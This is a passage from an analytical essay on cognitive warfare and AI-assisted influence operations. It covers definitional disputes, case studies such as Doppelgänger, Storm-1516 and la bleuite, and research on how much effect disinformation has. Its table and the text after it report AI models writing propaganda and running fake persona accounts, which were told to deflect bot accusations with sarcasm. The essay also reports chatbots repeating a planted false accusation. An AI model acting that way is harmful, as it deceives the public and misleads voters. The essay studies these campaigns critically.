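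By Rushing and colleagues' definition, the seven extra days count as a worse decision even though the rumour convinced no one. But a week of identical posts is hardly a sustained and adaptive contest, so this was a cognitive attack. It would become cognitive warfare if the firm read the ministry's reply, changed its story to say that officials had hidden the test results, and carried on for months.

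**Green.** The firm used no personal data, so it produced ordinary propaganda. The case would come much closer to cognitive warfare if the firm had bought a list of women who had recently searched for fertility treatment and sent each of them a different message, whether or not anyone at the ministry lost a day.

The disagreement would remain even if everybody knew all the facts. Suppose that no foreign service is involved and the accounts belong to frightened parents who believe the rumour. They coordinate their posts, adapt to the ministry's replies and want to affect people's decisions. Green's definition excludes them because they use no personal data. The other two don't clearly exclude them, because neither requires the actors to be foreign, hostile to the country or dishonest. A government could use that gap to label an uncomfortable protest movement as cognitive warfare.

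### Information, psychological and hybrid warfare

Older military terms cover parts of cognitive warfare. In NATO's usage, psychological operations are planned messages to approved audiences, meant to influence their attitudes and behaviour. Information operations are the staff work of advising commanders and coordinating such activities. If an army had wanted soldiers' families to refuse the vaccine, the unit that wrote the posts would have been running a psychological operation. Staff officers who timed the posts to coincide with a hack of the ministry's booking site would have been doing information operations. The hack itself would have been a cyber operation, because it attacked a network.

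Hybrid warfare means combining several instruments, usually without open war, so a rumour spread on its own isn't hybrid. A government would be waging hybrid warfare if it spread the rumour, hacked the booking site and stopped exports of a vaccine ingredient in the same week. A hybrid campaign need not be cognitive. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* gives the example of an attack on an energy network. Calling the attack "hybrid" means that the attackers combined hacking, proxies and economic pressure, but doesn't specify whether they wanted to disable the network or to destroy public confidence in a government that couldn't keep the power on.

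The same essay uses a bridge to explain how an ordinary military act can be part of cognitive warfare. A commander who destroys a bridge to cut a supply route may also frighten the people who live nearby, but that is a by-product. If he chooses the bridge because its loss will persuade them that their government can't protect them, the attack is part of cognitive warfare. The distinction is sensible, but the explosion looks the same in both cases, so outsiders can again seldom classify what they see without evidence of the attacker's intentions.

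NATO's scientists define cognitive warfare more loosely than psychological operations, which need at least a plan and an audience. Cognitive warfare can use any means and need not have a specific audience. The attackers may not know what change in behaviour they will get, and may simply want chaos. This broadens the concept but leaves an analyst with much less to look for.

### Is the concept stretched too far?

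In 2024 the political scientists Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal examined NATO's exploratory concept in *Frontiers in Big Data* and criticized it for conceptual stretching. Giovanni Sartori, also a political scientist, used that phrase in 1970 for making a word fit more cases by letting it mean less. Deppe and Schaal classed cognitive warfare as "a tactic" that combines old and new technologies to achieve cognitive effects, in war or short of it. This is a more modest definition than one that calls it a domain, a dimension or the fight itself.

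Krewson stretches the term. She tells readers that when they see families in a café scrolling through their phones instead of talking, they are seeing the cognitive battlefield. She argues that constant distraction makes people easier for an enemy to influence. That may be so, but a weakness isn't an attack. She also reports that logic drives only 2–15% of human thinking, and that emotion, instinct and unconscious processes account for the other 85–90%. The two ranges don't match, since 2% would leave 98%, and she concedes that the figures are disputed. It is also hard to see how anyone could measure these shares.

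An older complaint is that cognitive warfare is only a new name for an old concept. One writer in Small Wars Journal agrees with the critics who call it "old wine in a new bottle", because a loose definition covers both a Roman general who spreads false rumours before a battle and a Cold War disinformation campaign. He therefore looks for a stricter definition. The essay *"Cognitive Warfare" Fails the Cognitive Test* places the term in a longer American history, in which many people since 1945 have disliked the labels "psychological warfare" and "political warfare". The Army's return to the name "psychological operations" in 2026 suggests that this cycle of renaming hasn't ended.

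Cole Livieratos, an American Army officer who has written official concepts in this field, thinks the argument about novelty distracts from a worse problem. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, he argues that the new label lets the military avoid asking why its earlier information programmes failed. Congress cut the budget for military information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015, partly because nobody could say clearly what the money achieved. Livieratos expects the same to happen to cognitive warfare, because nobody could use the measures that Rushing and colleagues propose in a real war.

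The vaccine case shows why the effect of cognitive warfare is hard to measure. The rumour seems the obvious reason the ministry took nine days instead of two, but the minister may have been on holiday, the laboratory short of staff, or the officials on bad terms with one another. To know how much the rumour contributed, an analyst would need to see the same ministry in the same week without it. Livieratos thinks that even an observer inside the enemy's command post couldn't separate these causes. He concludes that nobody will ever measure the effect of cognitive warfare precisely, not that it has no effect.

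This is a serious problem for a definition based on effects. If nobody can show whether a rumour made a decision worse, an analyst who calls it cognitive warfare will never have to withdraw the claim. Krewson's account makes the claim even harder to refute. She says that people whose minds an enemy has changed usually think they reached their conclusions by their own logic, so a person's denial that he has been manipulated would fit her account. Conspiracy beliefs become self-sealing in much the same way.

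Definitions that rely on intention do better here, because orders and contracts sometimes leak, and an investigator could use them to clear a suspect as well as convict one. But many cases will stay undecided for years, which is awkward for officials who need to respond within hours.

### What people think and how they think

Defenders of the concept reply that critics misidentify what cognitive warfare targets. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* proposes that an activity belongs to the cognitive fight if its main objective includes "not just what people think, but how they think". Propaganda tries to replace one belief with another, whereas cognitive warfare, on this view, tries to change how people form beliefs.

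The essay's best example is the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. In March 2018, somebody poisoned him and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The evidence pointed to the Russian government, which responded with dozens of contradictory explanations, including that the poison came from a British laboratory, that the British had staged the attack, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. Such contradictions would be a mistake in ordinary propaganda, but the essay argues that Russia wanted people to decide that the truth was disputed and probably unknowable, and stop looking for it.

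Krewson reads Russia's response to the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta, Syria, in the same way. Russian outlets suggested that the rebels had carried out the attack or that somebody had staged the footage. The American government hesitated and then gave up its planned strikes. But several other things could explain that decision, including the memory of the false claims about weapons in Iraq, which she mentions herself.

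The reply is somewhat convincing, but the line between what people think and how they think isn't sharp. "Nobody can know who poisoned the Skripals" is itself a belief, and a survey could measure it like any other. If the dozens of stories about Salisbury changed how people think, those who saw them should also give up sooner on other questions, such as who sank a ship or why a vaccine trial stopped. Researchers could test this by showing some people many contradictory explanations for one event and then asking all participants to judge a different one.

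It would also help to specify which changes in thinking count. Darlage thinks the main one is haste. Rushing and colleagues include haste, but much of their Norland case is about delay, and the Salisbury stories were meant to keep people from reaching any settled judgement. A definition that covers causing hasty decisions, delayed decisions and indecision could end up including every bad decision that an opponent welcomes.

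James Giordano, who has worked on NATO's studies since 2018, offers a different defence. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) argues that cognitive warfare is more than "PSYOPS with better tools" because it works at three levels. Attackers can target the nervous system directly, influence how people interpret events, or break up the trust that holds a group together, and each level affects the other two. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise describes the activity as biological and social as well as psychological.

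The biological level is the strongest reason to call cognitive warfare a new concept, because a device or drug that dulled a commander's judgement would not be propaganda. However, it also has the fewest public examples. The cases that defenders describe, from Salisbury to the elections in Taiwan, consist almost entirely of messages, images and fake accounts, sometimes reinforced by a physical attack. The older terms "disinformation" and "psychological operation" usually describe these cases more precisely. The term "cognitive warfare" is useful mainly when there is evidence that the organisers wanted to disrupt judgement itself.

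## What have AI-driven information campaigns done so far?

Reports on AI-driven campaigns seldom contain proof that the organisers wanted to disrupt judgement itself. They contain many numbers, which may measure output (what the organisers publish), reach (how many real people see it) or effect (how it changes what those people believe or do). Suppose the fifty fake accounts in the town with the power cut publish 5,000 posts about the mayor, then view and repost one another's posts until the total passes a million views. If only 300 townspeople see a post and two of them change their minds, the campaign has a large output but a small reach and very little effect. An outsider would probably see only the 5,000 posts and the million views.

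### What AI makes cheaper

Generative AI has mainly made propaganda cheaper to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In 2023, the site began using a language model to rewrite other publishers' stories. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

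*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of the fact checks the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 concerned confirmed or suspected AI material, compared with 8% a year earlier. The charity's choice of what to check partly explains the rise, but is unlikely to account for all of a threefold increase.

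AI can also translate, create fake personas and reply to strangers. The table describes four operations that used it for different tasks. Microsoft reported on the Chinese network, OpenAI on the Russian and Iranian ones, and Anthropic on the commercial one.

| Operation | Who ran it | What AI did | Message | Output | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maui wildfires, 2023 | Chinese network that Microsoft calls Taizi Flood | Made pictures of burning roads and houses | The US government lit the fires to test a "weather weapon" | Posts in at least 31 languages | Unknown, but Microsoft thought such material swayed few people |
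| Doppelgänger, 2024 | Russian companies that worked for the Kremlin | Wrote comments, translated articles | Ukraine is corrupt, and helping it harms the West | Comments in five languages | Very few real users responded |
| Network of personas, 2025 | A firm with several clients | Wrote posts and decided when each account should comment, like or share | The clients' political views | More than 100 accounts | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral post |
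| Invented reporters, 2026 | Iranian operatives | Created seven journalists and wrote their articles | Fabricated news | Almost 100 stories | Readers of small and medium-sized outlets |

Only the story about Maui is clearly a conspiracy theory. Doppelgänger, best known for copying the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, mostly spread ordinary propaganda.

The firm in the third row used Anthropic's Claude to manage accounts as well as to write for them. The instructions were to reply with humour or sarcasm when other users accused an account of being a bot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the Iranian operation. The operation's organisers seem to have found a cleverer way to reach readers than the others did, by persuading real editors to publish their articles. But a hundred stories in minor outlets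 could still have had very few readers.

AI doesn't give a campaign a willing audience. In laboratory studies of persuasive chatbots, participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for several minutes, whereas a fake account has to get strangers' attention. In May 2024, OpenAI rated five covert operations that had used its models, including Doppelgänger, on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own network. None scored above two, meaning they had posted on several platforms without catching on in any real community.

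These reports may understate the danger, since companies can describe only the operations they catch, and the most skilful organisers may be the hardest to catch. Companies also have an interest in reporting that they stopped an abuse early. Organisers, however, have an interest in exaggerating their success. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people in one Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work. The historian Thomas Rid concluded from leaked documents that the Russian company behind Doppelgänger had exaggerated its achievements to its funders. Organisers may also not know how much effect their campaigns have, or may not want to find out.

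### Storm-1516

The Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516 has been better than most at finding an audience, largely by spreading its claims through others who already have one. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, described its methods in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The operators plant a false claim on social media or on a website that imitates a news organisation. State media, automated accounts and paid influencers then spread it in the hope that ordinary people will repeat it. Influencers matter most because they already know what their followers want to hear.

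Storm-1516 was making fake videos with hired actors before it relied much on AI, and now it often uses AI to replace the actors' faces. In 2024 it circulated a video that appeared to show somebody tearing up ballots for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, which suited people who already suspected a plot to steal the election. Linvill told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," but a campaign can reinforce what people already believe, and he thinks that is the aim.

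An earlier story shows how such a claim can reach people with power. In late 2023, DCWeekly published a fabricated report that associates of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had secretly bought two yachts for $75 million. Some members of Congress then mentioned yachts when they argued about aid to Ukraine. They were few, but they could vote on the aid. It is unclear whether the story changed any votes, because opponents of the aid had many other reasons to oppose it.

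Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues have tried to measure the effect of such stories. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the team followed Storm-1516's fabricated stories about Zelensky through social media and into Google searches. The team argues that Russia now seldom tries to change what people believe and instead tries to change what they talk about. Searches are better evidence of this than views, because a video can play while somebody scrolls past it, whereas a person who types a question is responding to the story, or at least to other people discussing it. The research is one of the few attempts to measure effect, but the effect it measures is on attention, and some of the people searching for Zelensky's yachts were presumably checking whether the story was false.

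### The 2026 midterms

In September 2026, before the American elections of 3 November, NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarised a New York Times report on classified American assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a new online operation. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that by late October, deepfakes of celebrities had been telling Americans for weeks not to vote for Democrats. The officials who publicly blamed Russia, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, are Democrats, but they sit on the intelligence committees and had read a classified report. They told reporters that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Himes also said there was no sign that any foreign country could or would interfere with the voting itself.

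The best-documented case began on Tuesday, 20 October, when a month-old X account posted two videos making a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate. NPR didn't name him, but the date and details match a video about James Talarico of Texas. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. That video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours of first appearing. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

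That is a considerable reach for an unknown account, but the view count overstates how many Texas voters saw the video. Some views came from bots, some people probably watched twice, and many viewers lived outside Texas. The state has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if every view had come from a different voter, fewer than 5% would have seen it. Nobody has published a measurement of what viewers came to believe.

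Another video used the name and photograph of a former intern for Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that she told the Associated Press the claims attributed to her were completely made up. The harm to her is easier to establish than any harm to Brown. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, called the video a "fairly low-tech fake". In the spring of 2024, Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* predicted that simple AI fakes would probably do better than sophisticated ones. The Brown video was simple, as Microsoft expected, but it may not have been successful.

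An accusation against one politician isn't in itself a conspiracy theory, because it needs no secret coordination. Talarico's spokesman came closer to one when he said that "the most powerful people in the world" were slandering Talarico to protect a corrupt political system. The evidence supports his claims about AI and foreign bots, but not his claims about who was behind them or why.

AI tools made by Google and Microsoft passed on false claims from the Talarico video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This gave the false accusation a second route to voters. Jessica Brandt, former head of the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, argues there that a chatbot can make a false claim more credible than any social media post could. Readers who distrust an anonymous account may well trust a chatbot's answer to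 their own question.

This seems to contradict tests by the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, which found between February and August that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But those theories, such as the ones about rigged voting machines, were years old and had many published rebuttals, whereas the Talarico video was new. Costello and his colleagues had a similar problem when their chatbot discussed the attempt on Trump's life within days of the shooting. Ahmed notes that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested also failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including content they had made themselves.

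After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that AI ads and foreign meddling did not appear to have changed the results. The experts it consulted thought they might instead have deepened divisions and reduced trust. That could be right, but these judgements came within ten days of the election. Americans' trust in their institutions was also falling long before deepfakes existed, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a few weeks of videos.

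### A comparison of 2016 and 2024

If AI has changed how campaigns work, the difference should be visible in the campaigns' posts. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared posts on X during about seven hours around a presidential debate in 2016 and another in 2024, and found three large changes.

- **Original posts:** these rose from 59% to 93% of the total, while retweets fell from 40% to almost nothing.
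- **Wording:** posts on the same subject became much less alike. The average overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.27, where 1 means identical wording and 0 means no shared words.
- **Timing:** in 2016, posts on unrelated subjects often appeared in the same second. In 2024, posts appearing together were more often about the same subject, with as many as 26 in one second.

The overlap score is the number of words that two posts share, divided by the number of different words across the two posts. "The lights went out before the rally" and "Somebody cut the power before the rally" share three of nine words, so they score 0.33. An exact copy scores 1. The fall in the average is therefore what one would expect if organisers had stopped copying messages and started asking a language model for hundreds of versions.

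But one would also expect this result from comparing a campaign with the general public. The 1,063 posts from 2016 came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian operation. The 132,923 posts from 2024 came from a general collection of tweets about the election, and nobody had attributed them to any operation. One group of similar posts from 2024 reported Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, a real event that news organisations and ordinary users would naturally have announced in their own words.

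The near-disappearance of retweets probably also reflects how the researchers who compiled the sample collected the posts, since people still repost constantly on X. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that different teams compiled the two sets, that ordinary users' habits may have changed, and that their results don't confirm the use of AI. Twenty-six posts on one subject in a single second look automated, but news outlets and advertisers also automate their accounts.

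A sound comparison would use a known operation from each period. Wack and colleagues' research on DCWeekly is stronger because they could follow one outlet before and after it adopted AI.

### What 112 British fakes could have done

The British study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues separates reach from effect more carefully than most. It examined 112 articles by the charity Full Fact about false material that AI had, or might have, helped to produce. A team at the charity counted an item as potentially harmful only if it gave a substantially false impression, enough people believed it for it to cause a particular harm, and those people were able and likely to act on it.

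Sixty-six of the 112 failed:

- 17 were wrong only in some minor way, such as an AI picture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in American custody, where he really was.
- 19 concerned something of no consequence, such as a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires.
- 24 had too few believers. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but most of the people who responded recognised it as a fake.
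- 6 had believers who couldn't do anything harmful about it, or had no wish to.

Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half of these had little or no potential for harm. But a fake video in which a Conservative member of parliament announced that he was joining a rival party had only about 2,000 views, and politicians discussed it at Prime Minister's Questions. The number of views is therefore a poor predictor of effect. A false claim has to reach a very large audience to sway an election, but it can mislead an official by reaching only that person.

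Eleven items fed conspiracy theories, mostly that the government was secretly or gradually taking away people's freedom. In one, an imitation of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that software would scan every phone in the country. According to others, the government planned to track people's shopping and fine them for buying unhealthy food, or to allow them only two flights a year. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues classed the potential harm from these items as increased susceptibility to conspiracy theories, which might in turn cause damage. They say that proving any of this harm occurred would require further research.

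The classification depends on the assumption that believing one conspiracy theory makes others more believable. Tschofenig's research on COVID-19 theories gives this some support, but nobody checked whether it held for the people who saw the phone-scanning video. The team judged belief partly from posted replies, and people who reply to a video aren't typical of those who watch it. The researchers could not estimate how many people might be affected by harms such as the spread of conspiracy beliefs.

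Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 cases and almost certain in another 13. In the other 66 the evidence was weaker, and some of the voices may have been human impersonators. Fact-checkers also choose items that seem worth checking, so these cases were probably more harmful than typical AI fakes. Many of the Starmer videos followed a nearly identical template, which suggests either one organiser or a lot of copying. Some of their makers may only have wanted to make money from popular videos.

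### "Nothing new under the algorithm"

Annastiina Kallius, an anthropologist at the University of Helsinki who has done research in Hungary for more than a decade, doubts that AI has changed political propaganda much. In a May 2026 talk in Estonia, "Nothing New Under the Algorithm", she discussed the AI videos that Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, used in its campaigns in the mid-2020s. CONNOR's *Critical Turns in Conspiracy Theory Studies* (2026) summarises the talk.

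Kallius argues that many of these videos showed a conspiratorial nightmare or a happy future that viewers could recognise as invented. She doesn't consider them deepfakes in the usual sense, because they didn't pretend to show something that had happened. She sees them as a continuation of older propaganda and thinks only the speed of production is new. Rikke Alberg Peters, a Danish scholar at the same conference, described similar AI videos on Instagram that show Western cities in 2050 "taken over" by Muslims. These videos revive the "great replacement" conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.

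If Kallius is right, labels and fact-checks won't help much, because viewers already know the videos are AI-generated and a picture of 2050 is hard to refute. Her research doesn't measure whether the videos changed anyone's opinion, though, and the speed of production could matter more than she allows. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people found statements more believable after seeing them repeatedly, so a party that can make a new version of the same frightening scenario every day may gain something from the repetition. But the effect won't grow in proportion to the number of videos if they all compete for the same half hour of a viewer's evening.

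### How planted suspicion destroyed an army's trust

During the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962, French intelligence officers ran one of the most damaging campaigns of this kind, and it needed no AI and almost no audience. They set out to convince the National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting for independence, that traitors had infiltrated its ranks. *Creating Conspiracy Theories* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the former US Army information officer Douglas Wilbur, uses the operation, known as *la bleuite*, to explain how planted conspiracy theories work.

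The French had already turned some FLN members in Algiers into agents. Captain Paul-Alain Léger then arranged for false evidence of many more traitors to reach the FLN in Kabylia, a mountainous region east of the city. The commander there, Colonel Amirouche, had suspects tortured. They named others, which seemed to confirm the plot and led to more arrests. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand, and many of the victims were loyal.

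Wilbur gives three reasons for its success. The French used a fear that the fighters already had, with some justification, since there were agents among them. They led the FLN to treat uncertainty as a sign of hostile intent, so that a missed meeting or a failed ambush could look like betrayal. They also made it risky to doubt the plot, because a fighter who called it imaginary was defending the suspects, as a traitor might.

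The suspicion behind the purge was also self-sealing in the way Keeley described, except that torture supplied the new evidence. Amirouche could act on his suspicion at once, and nobody around him could safely argue. An American voter who doubted the Talarico video could safely say so, and one who believed it could do little about it.

Wilbur claims that the operation weakened the FLN more effectively than direct military action, but he gives no figures to support the comparison, and Algeria became independent in 1962. He also warns that organisers can't control such theories once they spread. People add their own explanations, distrust of one institution extends to others, and a story meant for an enemy can return to the country that invented it.

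AI would make Léger's forgeries easier to produce today, and could add convincing voices and faces. The greatest risk may therefore come from fakes that reach a few frightened, isolated and powerful people, rather than from those with millions of views. Something similar happened in December 2025, when an African leader contacted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, because an AI video had convinced him that there had been a coup in France. He could find out the truth by asking Macron, whereas Amirouche could hardly ask the French which of his men were working for them.

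## How large are the effects of disinformation?

Most campaigns target whole publics, not single commanders or presidents, and researchers disagree about how much they achieve. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe three schools of thought. After 2016, one school argued that false information was very powerful and had helped elect Donald Trump and Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. A second replied that it does little more than leave people with some wrong facts. A third holds that particular falsehoods affect particular audiences in particular circumstances. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that research on film, radio and newspapers followed the same course in the twentieth century, from "powerful effects" after the First World War to "limited effects" in the 1940s and more conditional effects from the 1970s.

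Most of the current argument is between the second school and a group of psychologists who think it has gone too far.

### How much people see

The sceptics start with exposure, because a message can't persuade people who never see it. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that large numbers mislead the public when they are reported without the total they come from. Facebook estimated that posts by the Internet Research Agency, the company behind Russia's covert social media campaign in 2016, may have reached 126 million Americans. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

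The share of disinformation in what people see depends heavily on the total it is measured against. Fake news websites accounted for about 0.1% of everything Americans read and watched, including television, but untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. The two studies used different lists of sites, though most of the gap comes from how little time people spend on news. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

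Exposure is also very uneven. During the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical material online between 2016 and 2019. When Laurent Cordonier and Aurélien Brest tracked French internet users for 30 days, 61% visited no unreliable source.

In the best-known study of a real disinformation campaign, published in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and identified the posts that accounts they followed had written or reposted. In the last month of the election campaign, the average participant could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. One per cent of participants accounted for 70% of the Russian exposures, and 10%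 accounted for 98%. The most exposed were mostly strong Republicans. Eady's team found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's attitudes, hostility to the other party or vote.

This is good evidence against a large effect from those accounts, but it can't exclude a small one. Trump won the presidency by about 78,000 votes in three states, roughly 0.6% of the votes cast there, and a survey of 1,500 people can't detect a shift of that size. The study also covered only Twitter. It left out Facebook, where the Russian company's posts probably reached more people, and the stolen Democratic Party emails, which reached voters mainly through news reports.

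In 2023 the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay, with Felix Simon and Hugo Mercier, applied similar reasoning to generative AI and argued that fears about it were overblown. They expected AI to make false content more plentiful, polished and personal, but thought this would matter little while demand for such content stayed low and most people got their news elsewhere. In 2025, after a year of elections around the world, Simon and Altay still advised against panic, at least for the moment.

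Progress in AI has weakened part of this argument. Chatbots can now shift opinions by several points in a few minutes, which few people expected in 2023. The part about attention has held up better, because most of the operations that companies have exposed failed to find an audience. But it would fail if people started getting their news from chatbots that repeat planted stories, as two AI tools did with the video about James Talarico.

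### What counts as misinformation?

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the claim that misinformation is rare, arguing that its prevalence is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". Both sides agree that researchers usually measure misinformation by source, counting visits to a list of unreliable websites. This method counts an accurate weather report on an unreliable website as misinformation and misses a misleading headline in a reliable newspaper. It also mostly leaves out politicians' speeches, television, podcasts and private messages.

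Whether fake news appears to outperform real news can depend on how each is defined. In 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that the top fake election stories on Facebook had drawn more reactions than the top real ones. When Richard Rogers, a media scholar in Amsterdam, later removed highly partisan outlets such as Fox News from the fake category, reliable news came out well ahead. A 2018 study of Twitter found that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. But it covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so it left out nearly all ordinary news, including some of the most widely shared stories.

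The study that best shows what is at stake concerns COVID-19 vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They worked in three stages:

1. They showed vaccine stories to 18,725 people in experiments and measured how far each story changed their intention to get vaccinated.
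2. They used ratings by members of the public and a machine-learning program to predict the effect of every other story.
3. They multiplied each predicted effect by the number of people who had seen the story.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions more per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of the total for vaccine links. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines received far more. Nearly 55 million people on Facebook saw a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his injection. Its headline invited readers to conclude that the vaccine had killed him, though investigators didn't yet know the cause. The team estimated that the flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user and the unflagged stories by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, because far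 more people saw them.

If the estimate is right, a drop of 2.28 percentage points across 233 million users means about 5.3 million people no longer intended to get vaccinated, though some of them will have got vaccinated anyway. The total also depends on an assumption about how the effects of many headlines combine, and people probably pay more attention to a single headline in an experiment than they would in a feed.

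People who accept every number in this result can still draw opposite conclusions from it, depending on how they define "misinformation". Those who mean flagged falsehoods will read it as proof that the problem is tiny. Those who include misleading true stories will read it as proof that the problem is large and that fact-checkers have been looking in the wrong place. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* seems right that most researchers accept there is a major problem but disagree about what it is.

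The study gives less cause for alarm about information campaigns than about misinformation in general. A respected newspaper, not a hostile organiser, wrote the *Tribune* headline. Anti-vaccine groups shared it eagerly, but most of its influence came from the newspaper's wording. The wide definition therefore raises the estimate for misinformation, which does not require an intent to deceive, but barely changes the estimate for disinformation.

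### Symptom or cause?

The newest exchange is about causes. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree with Ecker's team that nobody should ignore misinformation. They accept that it shapes the form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but deny that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, distrust and political division explain both why people accept false stories and why they behave as they do. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that distrust makes false stories attractive and the stories deepen the distrust, so an estimate that leaves out such indirect effects will be too low.

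Some of the same researchers had earlier used a thought experiment to argue that misinformation is more than a symptom. If it were only a symptom, its disappearance overnight would change nothing else, which they find implausible. They compare misinformation to a match lit in a room full of oxygen. Both are necessary for the fire, but people reasonably blame the match.

Sceptics can answer that people who distrust doctors would soon find another reason to refuse vaccines, and Budak and colleagues point out that opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccines. The history of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is partial evidence against this answer. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper, later exposed as fraudulent, that linked the vaccine to autism, and newspapers covered the idea for years. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine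 fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003 and 2004. Uptake of most other vaccines barely moved, although parents who distrusted doctors in general would have refused those too. Still, the government had recently given the public false reassurance about beef and mad cow disease, so people had fresh reasons for doubt, which is close to what Tay and colleagues describe.

Other evidence on causes points in different directions:

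- **A rumour about Barack Obama.** Kim and Kim (2019) compared survey answers from before and after the rumour that Obama was a Muslim spread in 2008. More people believed it afterwards, but nearly all the increase came from people already inclined to dislike him, and it had no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him.
- **Fox News and vaccination.** Some American cable companies give Fox News a lower channel number, for reasons unrelated to local politics, and people who live there watch it more. Pinna and colleagues (2022) used this accident to estimate the channel's influence and found that more viewing led to fewer COVID-19 vaccinations.
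- **The 2020 election.** Kevin Arceneaux and Rory Truex surveyed Americans repeatedly around the vote. On election day nearly 75% of Republicans considered the result legitimate. Within a few days, as Trump claimed that Democrats had stolen the election, the figure was around 40%.

A fall of about 35 points in a few days is very large by the standards of persuasion research. Supporters of a losing candidate usually trust an election less, so the false claims can't account for all of it, and some Republicans may have answered out of loyalty rather than belief. But later research that discouraged such answers still found high levels of belief. The conspiracy theory came from the president, and every major news organisation reported it. This fits Budak and colleagues' argument that politicians and the mainstream media spread falsehoods to much larger audiences than anonymous accounts can reach.

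The disagreement about facts is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides accept that false claims can change beliefs, most effectively when they come from trusted people with large audiences. They differ over how often changed beliefs lead to changed behaviour, and whether small effects fade or build up.

Surveys tend to exaggerate false belief, which makes the effects of disinformation harder to measure. *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*, a Scientific American essay by Stephan Lewandowsky, Sander van der Linden and a colleague, states that disinformation usually explains the difference between justified and mistaken public beliefs. But many mistaken answers are guesses. Robert Luskin and colleagues found that 25% of people answered questions about such beliefs wrongly when pollsters encouraged guessing, 16% did so when "don't know" was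 an easy option, and 5% were confident in a wrong answer. Insincere answers, a problem in any survey of rare beliefs, can also make dangerous behaviour look common. In 2020, 4% of Americans surveyed said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19, but another team repeated the survey and traced all such answers to careless or mischievous respondents.

### A calculation with invented numbers

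The following example uses invented numbers to show how an effect that is strong in a laboratory can be very weak on average across a country, and what that average leaves out. In a country of ten million adults, 20% believe that the election commission rigs the vote. A hostile intelligence service circulates a video that supports this belief.

1. In an experiment, 25% of the people who watch the video hold the belief afterwards, compared with 20% of those who don't. The persuasion effect is 5 points.
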